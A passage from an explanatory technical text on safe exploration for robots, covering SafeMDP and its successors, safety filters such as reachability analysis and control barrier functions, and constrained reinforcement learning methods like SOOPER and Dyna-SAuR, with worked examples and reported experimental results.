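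| SNO-MDP, early stop | 78% |
| The 2018 method of Wachi and colleagues | 59% |
| SNO-MDP, no early stop | 49% |
| SafeMDP | 34% |

No method attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP was bound to do badly because it ignores reward. The rise from 49% to 78% is more informative because those two versions differ only in when they stop exploring.

A 2018 simulation by Wachi and colleagues suggests that a rover may lose more by not knowing where the scientifically interesting ground is than by not knowing which ground is safe. They used terrain near Holden Crater, once a candidate landing site for the rover Perseverance, and gave the rover one point for each step inside a region of scientific interest. Their method scored 67, compared with 45 for the 2012 method and 0 for SafeMDP. A rover that knew in advance which ground was safe scored 78, and one that also knew where the interesting region was scored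 458.

### When the ground changes too abruptly

All of these certificates depend on the assumed smoothness. Suppose the rover with a margin of 12 degrees is 2 metres from a cliff edge, where the ground steepens from 13 degrees to 60 within half a metre. The margin there falls from 12 to −35 degrees, a rate of 94 degrees per metre instead of the assumed 5, but the rover has already certified that ground as safe.

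A Lipschitz constant of 94 would have been correct, but the rover could then certify only

12 ÷ 94 ≈ 0.13 metres

and on a map of one-metre squares it would never move. To certify even the next square from a margin of 12 degrees, it has to assume that the ground changes by no more than 12 degrees per metre.

The Gaussian process fails in the same way. It predicted 11.1 degrees for a point 2 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The true value of −35 is 12 standard deviations below that, which is practically impossible under the model. More measurements can make the error worse. If the rover also measures 12 degrees at a point one metre behind it, the standard deviation 2 metres ahead shrinks from 3.8 to 1.6, and the lower end of the band rises from 3.4 degrees to 7.5. The band narrows even though the new measurement is further from the cliff, because a smooth curve through two equal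 readings is less likely to drop steeply.

Wachi and colleagues say they do not focus on all-or-nothing hazards such as rocks and cliffs. A rover would need another way to detect those, such as a forward-facing camera or laser. The method also requires each place to stay as safe as it was when the robot certified it. That is reasonable to expect of most Martian ground, but not of a warehouse aisle where someone may step out from behind a shelf.

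Even where the ground is smooth, the proofs for SafeOpt and SafeMDP require a value for B, the limit on roughness. According to *PACSBO* (2024), too high a value makes the robot overly cautious, while too low a value can lead it into unsafe exploration. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports no practical case in which anyone has turned realistic prior knowledge into a concrete value. In numerical experiments in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. The paper concludes that nobody can currently ensure that methods like SafeOpt are safe in practice, as long as their safety depends on this number.

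Researchers disagree about what to use instead. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes a version that bases safety on a Lipschitz constant, arguing that users should be able to interpret and check the assumptions behind a guarantee. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that Lipschitz constants are also unknown and about as hard to estimate. It instead estimates the roughness from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

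An engineer can at least use maps of similar terrain to argue for a figure in degrees per metre, whereas B has no such everyday meaning. Estimating from data avoids guesswork, but the data come from places the robot has already visited. Measurements on a plateau can't show how sharp its edge is, so any such proof still has to assume that the unseen ground resembles the ground the robot has measured.

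### When the robot does not go where it steers

SafeMDP makes no allowance for skids, which could carry a rover onto uncertified ground. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* allows for them with stricter tests for getting there and back:

- The robot may aim for a new place only if every place where it might end up on the way is certified and allows a return.
- For the return, the robot must have an action that has some chance of bringing it closer to its old safe set and no chance of taking it off certified ground. The method discards the places that fail, then tests the rest again, because some of them may have relied on a discarded place.

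For example, a rover driving north along a ledge might end up one square north, north-east or north-west. If the north-east square is uncertified, the method rules out the move, even if the rover would skid there only once in a thousand attempts.

The researchers compared their method with a 2019 successor to SafeMDP that plans as if every move succeeds. To make the comparison fairer, they modified the older method to check the next intended position and replan if that position looked unsafe.

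| Simulated test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid, 80 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| | 2019 method | 35% | 65% |
| Ground robot in continuous space, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% |
| | 2019 method | 42% | 50% |
| Robot arm among bottles, 55 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 76% to 82% | 0% to 4% |
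| | 2019 method | 36% | 51% |

On the grid, the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. Few real robots are that unreliable, so the older method would probably do better in ordinary use. The new method had no violations in 80 trials, but with so few trials its true violation rate could still be as high as about 4%.

In continuous space the robot can be at any point, not only at the centre of a square, and keeping track of every safe point takes too much computation. The researchers therefore dropped the return test there, so the robot can get stuck. In about 23% of the trials it neither reached the goal nor broke the limit. They attribute the remaining violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. Another version narrowed its error band slightly whenever it ran out of places to explore. It reached the goal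 in 88% of trials but broke the limit in 10%.

The bottle test is closer to household work. A simulated arm had to push its way across a table past bottles that looked alike but differed in weight and balance, without tipping any of them more than about 18 degrees. The researchers repeated the task on a real Franka arm with Pringles cans filled with rocks and packing foam. In two arrangements of the cans, the arm got across without tipping any of them too far. An arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over, but this is a weak comparison because that arm ignored safety altogether.

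Computing time is another limit because it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long to process, unless the robot discards the redundant ones.

The designers must also estimate in advance how much the robot's movements vary. The bottle test used two estimates. With the lower estimate, the arm reached the goal in 45 of 55 trials and tipped a bottle too far in two. With the higher estimate, it never tipped a bottle too far but reached the goal only 42 times. If a real robot skids further than its designers assumed, it may aim for places that the method should have ruled out.

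## Safety filters that override a robot's intended action

SafeMDP and similar methods decide which place a robot should visit next. On the way there, the robot's controller still sends dozens of motor commands a second, and any of them could be wrong because of a bug or a half-trained policy. A safety filter checks each command just before it reaches the motors and replaces any that could lead to harm. It needs no information about the task, so the same filter can be used with both a delivery program and a mapping program.

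Control engineers have invented several kinds of filter under different names. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) show in *The Safety Filter* that they all have the same three parts.

### A fallback, a monitor and a rule for intervening

Suppose a robot is exploring an unfamiliar building. Its laser scanner shows 5 metres of free floor ahead, it can brake at 2 m/s², and it takes 0.2 seconds to react. A simple filter for this robot could consist of:

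- a fallback, which is a backup policy that keeps the robot out of trouble. Here it brakes in a straight line until the robot stands still.
- a monitor, which checks whether the fallback would still work after the intended command. Here it checks whether the robot could stop on floor it has already seen to be free.
- a rule for intervening. Here the filter passes on the command if the check succeeds and brakes if it fails.

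The stopping distance is the reaction distance plus the braking distance, as for the warehouse cart. Setting it equal to the free floor gives the highest speed v that the monitor will approve:

0.2·v + v²/(2 × 2) = 5, so v ≈ 4.1 m/s

When the robot approaches a wall, its speed limit falls to 2.5 m/s at a distance of 2 metres. The limit rises if the scanner reveals more free floor.

The monitor has to intervene while the robot can still avoid a collision. A robot driving at 4 m/s towards a wall 1 metre away needs 4.8 metres to stop, so no command can prevent a collision. The safe set therefore excludes states like this one as well as the collisions themselves.

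Hsu and colleagues prove that if the fallback passes the monitor's check at the start, the robot stays safe whatever its main program proposes. Every approved command leads to a state from which the fallback still works. If the next command fails the check, the robot can use the fallback that the monitor approved one step earlier, though it may never need to.

They apply this proof to a robot in an unmapped building, much like the one above. The filter treats all unseen floor as occupied. New scans only add to the free floor, so a stop that was possible before remains possible. The proof assumes that nothing in the building moves, that the robot knows its position and speed exactly, and that the scanner never marks an obstacle as free floor.

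Braking is a good fallback only for machines that are safe at rest, so a drone needs to hover or climb instead. A braking filter also doesn't prevent a robot from getting stranded, since it would let a rover drive into a crater it can't climb out of, as long as the rover could still stop. Preventing this requires a test of whether the robot can get back, like the one in SafeMDP.

### Three ways to check a command

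Reachability analysis computes in advance every state from which the robot can avoid failure. It treats the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent who always picks the worst disturbance the model allows, such as a gust of wind or a slipping wheel. The computer works backwards from the failures with the equation

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over commands of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

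where g(s) is the distance to the nearest obstacle in state s. V(s) is the closest the robot will ever come to an obstacle if it always picks the best command and the opponent always picks the worst disturbance. The robot is safe as long as V is not negative.

At 3 m/s, the exploring robot needs 2.85 metres to stop. It has 5 metres of free floor, so V is 2.15 metres. If its braking rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2 m/s², the opponent picks 1.5. The robot then needs 3.6 metres to stop, and V falls to 1.4 metres.

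A reachability filter changes a command only if it would make V negative, so no other valid filter interferes less. But the computation needs a value of V for every state. At 100 values per variable, two variables such as distance and speed give 10,000 states, and six give a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

Neural networks can approximate V for more complicated robots. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations*, a 2026 paper on robot navigation, learned filters did well in simulation.

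They succeeded in more than 90% of runs in conditions like those of their training, compared with 58.5% for a hand-tuned control barrier function. The method in that work applies only to surroundings where nothing moves. Hsu and colleagues also warn that a filter that relies on a neural network's estimate of V has no guarantee.

A control barrier function is a formula h that is positive or zero inside a safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may shrink. In its simplest form, the rule is

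dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. Under this rule, h can't fall faster than h₀·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. For the exploring robot, h can be the spare stopping distance, with d for the free floor ahead:

h = d − 0.2·v − v²/4

If u is the robot's acceleration, working out dh/dt turns the rule into a limit on u:

u ≤ (α·h − v) / (0.2 + v/2)

At 3 m/s with 5 metres of free floor, h is 2.15 metres. With α = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is −0.5 m/s², so the robot has to brake gently. With α = 2, it may accelerate at up to 0.8 m/s². The filter sends the permitted command closest to the intended one. A reachability filter would let the robot accelerate fully at this point and make it brake hard later. The barrier gives smoother motion but rules out some commands that would have been safe.

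Finding h is the hard part. It takes a few lines of algebra for a robot driving straight at a wall, but there is no general method for complicated robots.

A filter can also simulate the fallback before every command, which requires neither a table of states nor a formula for h. Suppose the robot drives at 4 m/s, so it needs 4.8 metres to stop, and its main program keeps commanding the same speed. At fifty commands a second, the robot covers 8 centimetres per command. If the scanner reveals no new floor, three commands would shrink the free distance from 5 metres to 4.92, 4.84 and then 4.76. The filter passes the first two commands and replaces the third with braking.

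After a few steps of braking, the check succeeds again and the main program regains control. The robot can then jerk between driving and braking, which engineers call chattering. Any filter that only switches between two policies can have this problem.

If the braking rate is uncertain, the filter has to simulate the whole range. At 4 m/s, a rate between 1.5 and 2 m/s² gives a stopping distance between 4.8 and 6.1 metres, so the filter would reject that speed. This approach suits complicated robots better than a table of states, but it depends heavily on the fallback. If the robot could swerve around a box but its fallback only brakes, the filter will stop it in front of the box. Some filters therefore search for a new escape plan at every step, which takes more computing. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three fallback-based filters by the set of states in which each one does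 not override the main program.

### A drone that learned to fly without crashing

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tested a reachability filter on real quadrotors. The drone had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The filter modelled only height and vertical speed, and allowed for errors of up to 1.5 m/s² in the vertical acceleration. A separate onboard controller kept the drone level, and motion-capture cameras measured its position.

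The first flight began in mid-air with every gain of the learning controller set to zero, so the drone fell. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the drone came to a hover just above the floor, where it chattered for a while. The overrides also slowed the learning, because the drone's movements gave little information about what the learner's own commands would have done.

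After about 40 seconds, the learning controller got the drone to climb towards its target. After 60 seconds, the drone was roughly following a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres, and the filter intervened only during the steep descents. The drone never hit the floor.

On the second flight, the filter used a Gaussian process to replace the fixed error limit with one estimated from flight data. The estimate from the first 10 seconds was too optimistic and made the safe set too large. But the filter also checked whether new measurements fitted the model, and as they drifted towards the edge of the predicted range, it made the drone climb. A new estimate based on 20 seconds of data gave a smaller safe set, and the drone went back to following its path.

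The third test used a lighter drone and an error limit of 2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. The drone hit the ground repeatedly when the filter ran without the check on the model. When the check was also running, the drone stayed away from the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

Fisac and colleagues show one flight of each kind, which gives little evidence of how often the check would work. The fan may also have been an easier test than a sudden downdraught, because its effect grew gradually as the drone descended, giving the filter time to detect the mismatch.

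### Exploring cluttered spaces with a learned policy

*Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter with a policy that learns where to explore. The robot divides its map into square cells, and at each step a neural network proposes a move to one of the eight neighbouring cells. The filter rejects moves that leave the map or enter an obstacle, as well as diagonal moves between two blocked cells. It replaces a rejected move with the permitted move closest to it in direction.

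During training, the policy earned a point for each newly discovered cell and lost one whenever the filter overrode it. When it discovered nothing, its reward depended on whether it moved towards promising unexplored areas. The researchers tested it on 100 random simulated maps, each 50 metres square with 45 round obstacles. In the median run, the robot took about 605 steps to see 95% of the map. A policy rewarded only for finishing the map, with no penalty for overrides, covered 6.7% in 1,000 steps.

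The researchers compared eight versions, all of which used the filter, so the comparison shows the effect of the reward but not the effect of the filter. Policies penalised for overrides generally needed fewer of them. The filter still intervened occasionally, and more often as the researchers added obstacles.

Calzolari and colleagues also ran the policy 20 times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in small arenas with LEGO blocks as obstacles. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position. In ten runs in a 4-by-5-metre arena, the robot typically covered over 95% of the map within 13 steps. In ten runs in a 6-by-5-metre arena, it reached 80% after 28 steps. They do not report the number of collisions.

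This filter does not account for stopping distance, because it checks cells rather than speeds. That is reasonable for a robot that walks from the centre of one cell to the next and then scans again. At 4 m/s, the exploring robot from the earlier example would need a second filter that checks its motor commands.

### The dispute over lost performance

The usual complaint about safety filters is that they make robots too cautious. For example, if the exploring robot's designers assume that it brakes at only 1 m/s², in case the floor is slippery, its top speed with 5 metres of free floor ahead drops from 4.1 to 3.0 m/s, even on dry concrete.

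The problem is worse around people. If the filter must allow for anyone in view walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, it limits the robot to 0.6 m/s when someone is 1 metre away. It stops the robot entirely when someone is 30 centimetres away, because the person could cover that distance before the robot reacts. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, measured how much a safety filter slows a simulated miniature racing car. The car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and finished all 60 with one. Its average lap time was 31.4 seconds with a cautious filter setting and 30.4 seconds with a permissive one. The 15 laps it completed without a filter averaged 23.6 seconds, though those may have been on the easier tracks.

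Filters can also interfere with learning. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, found that replacing unsafe commands with safe ones generally disrupts Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. They also found a simple workaround. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes how a filter can hide the differences between unsafe actions. If it changes accelerations of 0, 1 and 2 m/s² all to −1, all three produce the same reward, so the learning algorithm can't identify 0 as the least bad.

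Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a paper from the 2026 IASEAI conference, argue that none of this has to limit what a robot eventually achieves. They prove that a policy can ignore safety altogether during training and still end up as good as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter is in place during training and afterwards. The proof makes these main assumptions:

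- The filter is perfect. It overrides a command only if that command could take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, and it never misses one that could.
- Training always starts inside that safe set.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the robot's surroundings change their rules over time.
- The learning method would find the best policy in an ordinary MDP.

The core of the proof is short. Let φ(s, a) be the command that the filter sends when the policy proposes a in state s, and let Q be the long-run reward of a command if the robot acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

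max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

Suppose only accelerations from −2 to −1 m/s² are safe at some moment. A perfect filter leaves those commands unchanged and replaces any other command with one of them. The policy can therefore still produce every safe acceleration, including the best one, and no others. The same is true in every state, so the best policy with the filter earns the same reward as the best safe policy.

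Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection for safe learning. In one, a car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. They ran each method five times per task.

The car had no collisions during training when it used a filter that simulated its fallback. It had some collisions with a filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of V, but fewer than with either of two learning methods that had no filter. The policies trained with filters did at least as well at the tasks as those trained without. On the circle task, the car learned faster with the simulating filter and achieved a clearly better result, probably because it wasted less time driving into walls.

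The count of zero collisions excludes any that occurred while the filter's fallback was being learned. According to the extended version, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), learning the fallback took two million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks. Developers working with a real robot would have to obtain the fallback another way or train it in a simulator, in which case it might not work on the robot.

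The theorem and the complaint are mostly about different things. The theorem covers the final result but not the speed of learning, so it is consistent with the 2017 drone's slow start. It also assumes a perfect filter, which Hsu and colleagues say is out of reach for most robots of practical interest. A robot that has to assume a slippery floor will stay slow on dry concrete however long it trains. The theorem does show that overriding commands does not by itself have to reduce performance.

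It also gives a good reason to train with the filter switched on. Two 2026 papers, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) and *FAITH* (2026), do this so that the policy can adapt to the overrides. If engineers instead add a filter to a finished policy, they have much weaker assurances. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) proves that the loss of reward is then at most

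√2·γ·ε·√δ / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. ε is the most that one action can gain or lose compared with the policy's usual behaviour, and δ measures how much the filter changes the policy's choices. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 1,400 points. If the robot can earn at most one point per step, its total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the limit doesn't rule out losing all of it. The real loss may be small, but the formula doesn't show that.

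### When the filter's information is wrong

A filter that is too cautious wastes time, but one with a wrong model can approve a crash. Suppose the exploring robot drives onto a wet floor that halves its braking rate to 1 m/s². The filter still calculates with 2 m/s², so it approves 4.1 m/s with 5 metres of free floor. The robot now needs

0.2 × 4.1 + 4.1²/(2 × 1) ≈ 9.2 metres

to stop. If there is a wall at the end of the free floor, the robot hits it at about 2.9 m/s, with the brakes fully on and every check passed.

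Borquez and Fisac tested this kind of mismatch by lowering the friction of the simulated race track from 1.05 to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. The permissive filter let the car use up to 55% of its remaining margin in one step, and the cautious one allowed up to 8%. The car crashed in all 60 laps without a filter, in 10 with the permissive filter and in none with the cautious one. Extra margin can therefore make up for some errors in the model, though nobody can say in advance how much is enough.

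Another filter became more cautious when the driving policy was in an unfamiliar situation. With it, the car finished all 60 slippery laps, half a second faster on average than with the cautious filter. But the filter could not measure friction. It slowed the car at sharp corners because the policy had not trained on them, and those happened to be where low friction was dangerous. It would have stayed permissive on a wet but familiar straight.

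Ordinary bugs can cause a collision just as a wet floor can. If a new scanner reports distances in feet and the filter reads them as metres, the filter treats 5 metres of free floor as 16.4 metres. It then approves a speed of 7.7 m/s, and the robot hits the wall at about 6.8 m/s. If the units are correct but the data are half a second old, a robot driving at 4.1 m/s is 2 metres closer to the wall than the filter calculates. It hits the wall at about 2.9 m/s, even on a dry floor.

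The fallback can also contain the mistake. The Hitomi satellite's protective mode was supposed to stop its rotation, but incorrect thruster settings made the satellite spin faster. Even an otherwise perfect monitor would not have helped if it had used the same settings to predict the thrusters' effect. Samani and Atkeson write that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict, and that a monitor must hand over control early enough for the fallback to work.

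Some of these errors are easy to guard against. A filter can subtract the distance the robot has covered since the last scan, and brake if the scan is too old. Whenever it brakes, it can compare the robot's actual and predicted deceleration, as the drone's filter compared its model with the air near the fan. On the wet floor, one firm braking test at low speed would have revealed the problem. A filter that contains a neural network is harder to check, because nobody can read it line by line.

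Keeping the filter separate from the main program, as engineers do with a certified emergency stop, does not protect the robot from an incorrect value that both programs use. If both use a braking rate of 2 m/s², both will allow a speed of 4.1 m/s on the wet floor.

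## Learning on real hardware with a cautious policy to fall back on

A filter that assumes the wrong braking rate will repeat the same mistake until its model changes. One remedy is to let the robot keep learning while it works. Roboticists usually train a policy in a simulator first, but the real machine may have noisier sensors and different friction. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) describes how a simulator may be too unrealistic to finish training a legged robot, while a robot that learns on real hardware will probably fall and may break.

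The project behind that article, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, aimed to teach a robot to walk without a single fall, using a recovery policy that could take over from the learner. SOOPER, the algorithm Wendl and colleagues propose, also relies on a trusted policy, but adds a way of learning that makes the robot need it less over time.

### Reward under a cost budget

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract points for them. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points per parcel and loses 5 per collision. A careful policy that delivers 6 parcels an hour without collisions earns 60 points. A reckless one that delivers 15 parcels and hits something 10 times earns 100, so the robot learns the reckless policy.

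A constrained MDP avoids this by keeping two separate scores. Every step has a reward r and a cost c, and the designer sets a budget d for the cost. The robot looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ) ] while E[ Σ γᵗ·c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs and γ is the discount factor. With a cost of 1 per collision and a budget of 0.1 per hour, the reckless policy is out of the question however many parcels it delivers.

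The budget applies to every run, including the first.

### How SOOPER decides when to fall back

SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that stays within the budget but may do the task poorly. Designers can train this policy in many versions of a simulator, with different motor strengths or leg lengths, and add a penalty wherever the versions predict different outcomes. They can also train it on old recordings and add a penalty for actions that the recordings cover badly.

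The robot also learns a model of its dynamics. SOOPER's model is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data. The networks make similar predictions where there is plenty of data and tend to disagree elsewhere. SOOPER uses the spread of their predictions, σ, as its measure of uncertainty.

On each run, the robot follows a new, more ambitious policy for as long as every intended action passes a test:

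C + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

C is the cost the robot has already accumulated, and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes action a now and then follows the cautious policy. SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by adding λ·σ to the predicted cost of every future step, where λ is a fixed weight. If the test fails, the robot takes the cautious policy's action instead.

Suppose a small race car has a cost budget of 10 per run, ignoring the discount. It has accumulated a cost of 4 and is about to steer towards a gap between two obstacles. The model predicts a further cost of 3, and the uncertainty adds 1. The total is 8, so the car may go ahead. Closer to the gap, the predicted further cost rises to 4 and the uncertainty adds 2.5. The total is now 10.5, which is over budget, so the cautious policy takes over.

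Once the car has collected more data near the gap, the uncertainty might add only 1, making the total 9, and the car could drive through. But if it had accumulated a cost of 6 on the way, the total would be 11 and it would have to fall back on the cautious policy.

This works like a safety filter, except that SOOPER's test allows some harm as long as the expected total stays within the budget.

### Why simulated runs end at the fallback

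After every real run, SOOPER updates the dynamics model and trains the ambitious policy inside it, where crashes are harmless. A simulated run ends as soon as the test fails. The ambitious policy then receives one final reward, a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the cautious policy would collect from that point.

Suppose a shortcut close to an obstacle would earn 50 points if the car could drive all of it. On the real track, the car would fail the test after earning 10 points, and the cautious policy would earn 15 more, for a total of 25. A wider route earns 40 points without failing the test. If simulated runs continued past a failed test, the policy would learn to take the shortcut, which would earn 50 points in simulation but only 25 on the real track. Because simulated runs end at a failed test, the shortcut scores 25 in training too, and the policy learns the wider route.

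Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER without these early endings on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a race car, and the costs stayed high in both. With the endings, the costs fell, and the robot used its cautious policy less often as training went on.

Training also includes a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. Without it, the car might keep taking the wider route and never find out that a narrower one is safe. Uncertain places are also less likely to pass the test during the real run, so the robot is steered towards the least familiar places that still pass. SOOPER therefore doesn't need a separate exploration phase, unlike SNO-MDP.

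### What the proofs promise and assume

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run of the training. They also limit the cumulative regret, which is the total reward the robot loses during training compared with the best policy that respects the budget. After N runs, it grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2)·√N

where Γ measures how much the robot can still learn about its dynamics from that many runs. If Γ stayed constant, the average loss per run would halve each time the number of runs quadrupled. If Γ grew as fast as N^(1/7), the limit would grow in proportion to N and no longer promise any improvement.

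Both results rest on several assumptions:

- The noise in the robot's motion is independent from step to step and follows a bell curve.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how fast they change.
- The dynamics also obey a known limit on roughness, the same kind of number that makes SafeOpt's guarantee hard to use in practice.
- The true dynamics lie inside the model's error band.
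- The cautious policy stays within the budget for every version of the dynamics that seems possible at the start. From any state, its expected cost is also no higher than that of the best policy.

The last assumption is hard for a policy from a simulator to meet. Driving slowly may keep a car safe on an open floor, but the policy must also do well when it takes over in the middle of a fast turn.

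The proof also requires a very large weight on uncertainty:

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)·β/σ₀

Here C̄ is roughly the highest cost of a single step, n is the number of variables in the state, β sets the width of the model's error band and σ₀ is the size of the noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 6, β = 2 and σ₀ = 0.1, λ is about 6,800. A model uncertainty of 0.01 would then add 68 to the estimated cost of each step, so a car with a budget of 10 would never leave its cautious policy.

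In the experiments, λ is adjustable. On the pole-balancing task, raising it made the robot keep to its budget more reliably but perform worse. As with SafeMDP, the experiments therefore test a less cautious method than the one in the proof.

An ensemble's predictions can also be similar but wrong. If a car has only ever driven on a dry floor and cannot sense moisture, all its networks will predict dry grip on a wet one. Because their predictions will be similar, the test will add almost nothing for uncertainty.

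### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The main comparison covers five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a two-legged walker and a race car. For each task, the researchers trained a cautious policy in a simulation with altered physics, then continued training with the correct physics. The race car's first simulator, for example, left out how the tyres interact with the ground.

They compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same cautious policy. SAILR also hands control to a backup policy, while CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard ways of solving a constrained MDP and do not guarantee safety during training. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On tasks where another method also stayed within the budget, SOOPER performed as well or better.

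Some further tests show how much depends on the cautious policy:

- Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the target that a simulated robot had to reach. A hand-written fallback that simply braked also kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with a cautious policy that already knew how to reach a larger target. Robots that learned the task from scratch did not master it within 200 runs.
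- They added random errors of up to 0.25 to motor commands that ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER still kept to the budget, although these errors break the proof's assumption about noise and the cautious policies had trained without them.
- They replaced the pole-balancing robot's sensor readings with small greyscale camera images. SOOPER again stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible performance.

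The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in the motors and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. The cautious policy came from a simulator. In five training runs, the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as it did under the cautious policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. SOOPER also improved safely on a cautious policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

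This is stronger evidence than a simulation could provide, because the delays and the grip of the tyres were real. But the obstacles did not move, and there were no people on the track. The method also requires the car to return to a starting position after each run. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without such resets to future work.

### A low average cost can still include a crash

A run could include a gentle collision and still count as safe. While the race car was touching a tyre, its cost was its kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, so the cost of hitting a tyre at 2 m/s was sixteen times that of nudging it at 0.5 m/s. The car also incurred a cost for leaving the arena. Tolerating gentle collisions makes sense for a toy car among tyres.

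A manoeuvre can also pass SOOPER's test despite a small chance of a serious crash. Suppose the car has accumulated a cost of 4, uncertainty adds 1, and the next manoeuvre has a 1% chance of a crash that costs 400. The crash adds only 4 to the expected cost, so the total is 9 and the manoeuvre passes with a budget of 10. Tracking the accumulated cost stops the car from exceeding its budget through many small bumps, but it records a serious crash only after the crash has happened.

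If every crash costs 1, no run has more than one and nothing else has a cost, an undiscounted budget is simply a limit on the chance of a crash per run. Over a training period of 500 independent runs at that limit, the results would be:

| Budget per run | Expected crashes in 500 runs | Chance of no crash at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 61% |
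| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 95% |

A robot that must not crash even once therefore needs a tiny budget, and it is hard to verify that the robot stays within it. By the 3/n rule from the Waymo school bus example, confirming a crash rate below 0.0001 would take 30,000 runs without a crash, or 500 hours of driving at one run a minute. A budget of zero would not help the robot learn, because the estimated total can never be below zero. Every action would fail the test, and the cautious policy would stay in control permanently.

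Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 and 60 commands a second, a crash five seconds into a run counts for 5% as much as one at the start. Wendl and colleagues use discounted costs in their proofs but report undiscounted ones in their experiments.

A stricter approach is to limit the chance of ever entering a forbidden state during a run. Wendl and colleagues call this an important next step for SOOPER. This still doesn't guarantee safety, because if the noise has no upper limit, a large enough disturbance can make any policy fail.

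### Dyna-SAuR, which learns its own filter

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) takes this stricter approach. Like a reachability filter, its method, Dyna-SAuR, tries to keep the robot in states from which some policy can still avoid failure, here for a set time and with high probability.

Dyna-SAuR has no trusted policy to fall back on during training. Designers give it a definition of failure, such as a pole tilting more than 24 degrees, and some initial data from the robot. It then repeats four steps:

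1. It trains an ensemble of networks as a dynamics model and marks where the model's predictions are reliable.
2. It trains a safety filter inside that model. The filter earns a point for every step on which the simulated robot stays both safe and within the reliable region, and a large penalty when the robot leaves either. A smaller penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more than it needs to.
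3. It trains a control policy with the filter switched on, partly in the model and partly on the robot.
4. It adds the new data from the robot. The reliable region grows, so the next filter can be less strict.

In the pole-balancing task, for example, the controller pushes the cart with a force between −1 (left) and 1 (right). When the pole leans to the right, the filter sets a strictness u between 0 and 1 and allows only forces of at least 2u − 1. At u = 0.25, the limit is −0.5, which rules out only hard pushes to the left. At u = 0.75, the cart has to be pushed to the right with a force of at least 0.5.

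Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation, with ten training runs per task. The cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track without running off it or letting the pole tilt too far. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per training run and outperformed the two other safe-learning methods. On a harder task, controlling a two-legged walker with six motors, it performed about as well as the better of those two. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures there than the methods it was compared with, but the filter's reliable region grew less than on the cart.

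The owner of an expensive robot needs to know the absolute number of failures as well as the relative reduction. If an ordinary method makes a robot fall 20,000 times, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 200 falls. If one fall in ten breaks a part worth €1,000, the repairs cost €20,000. For a machine like Ingenuity, even the cart's single failure would be too many.

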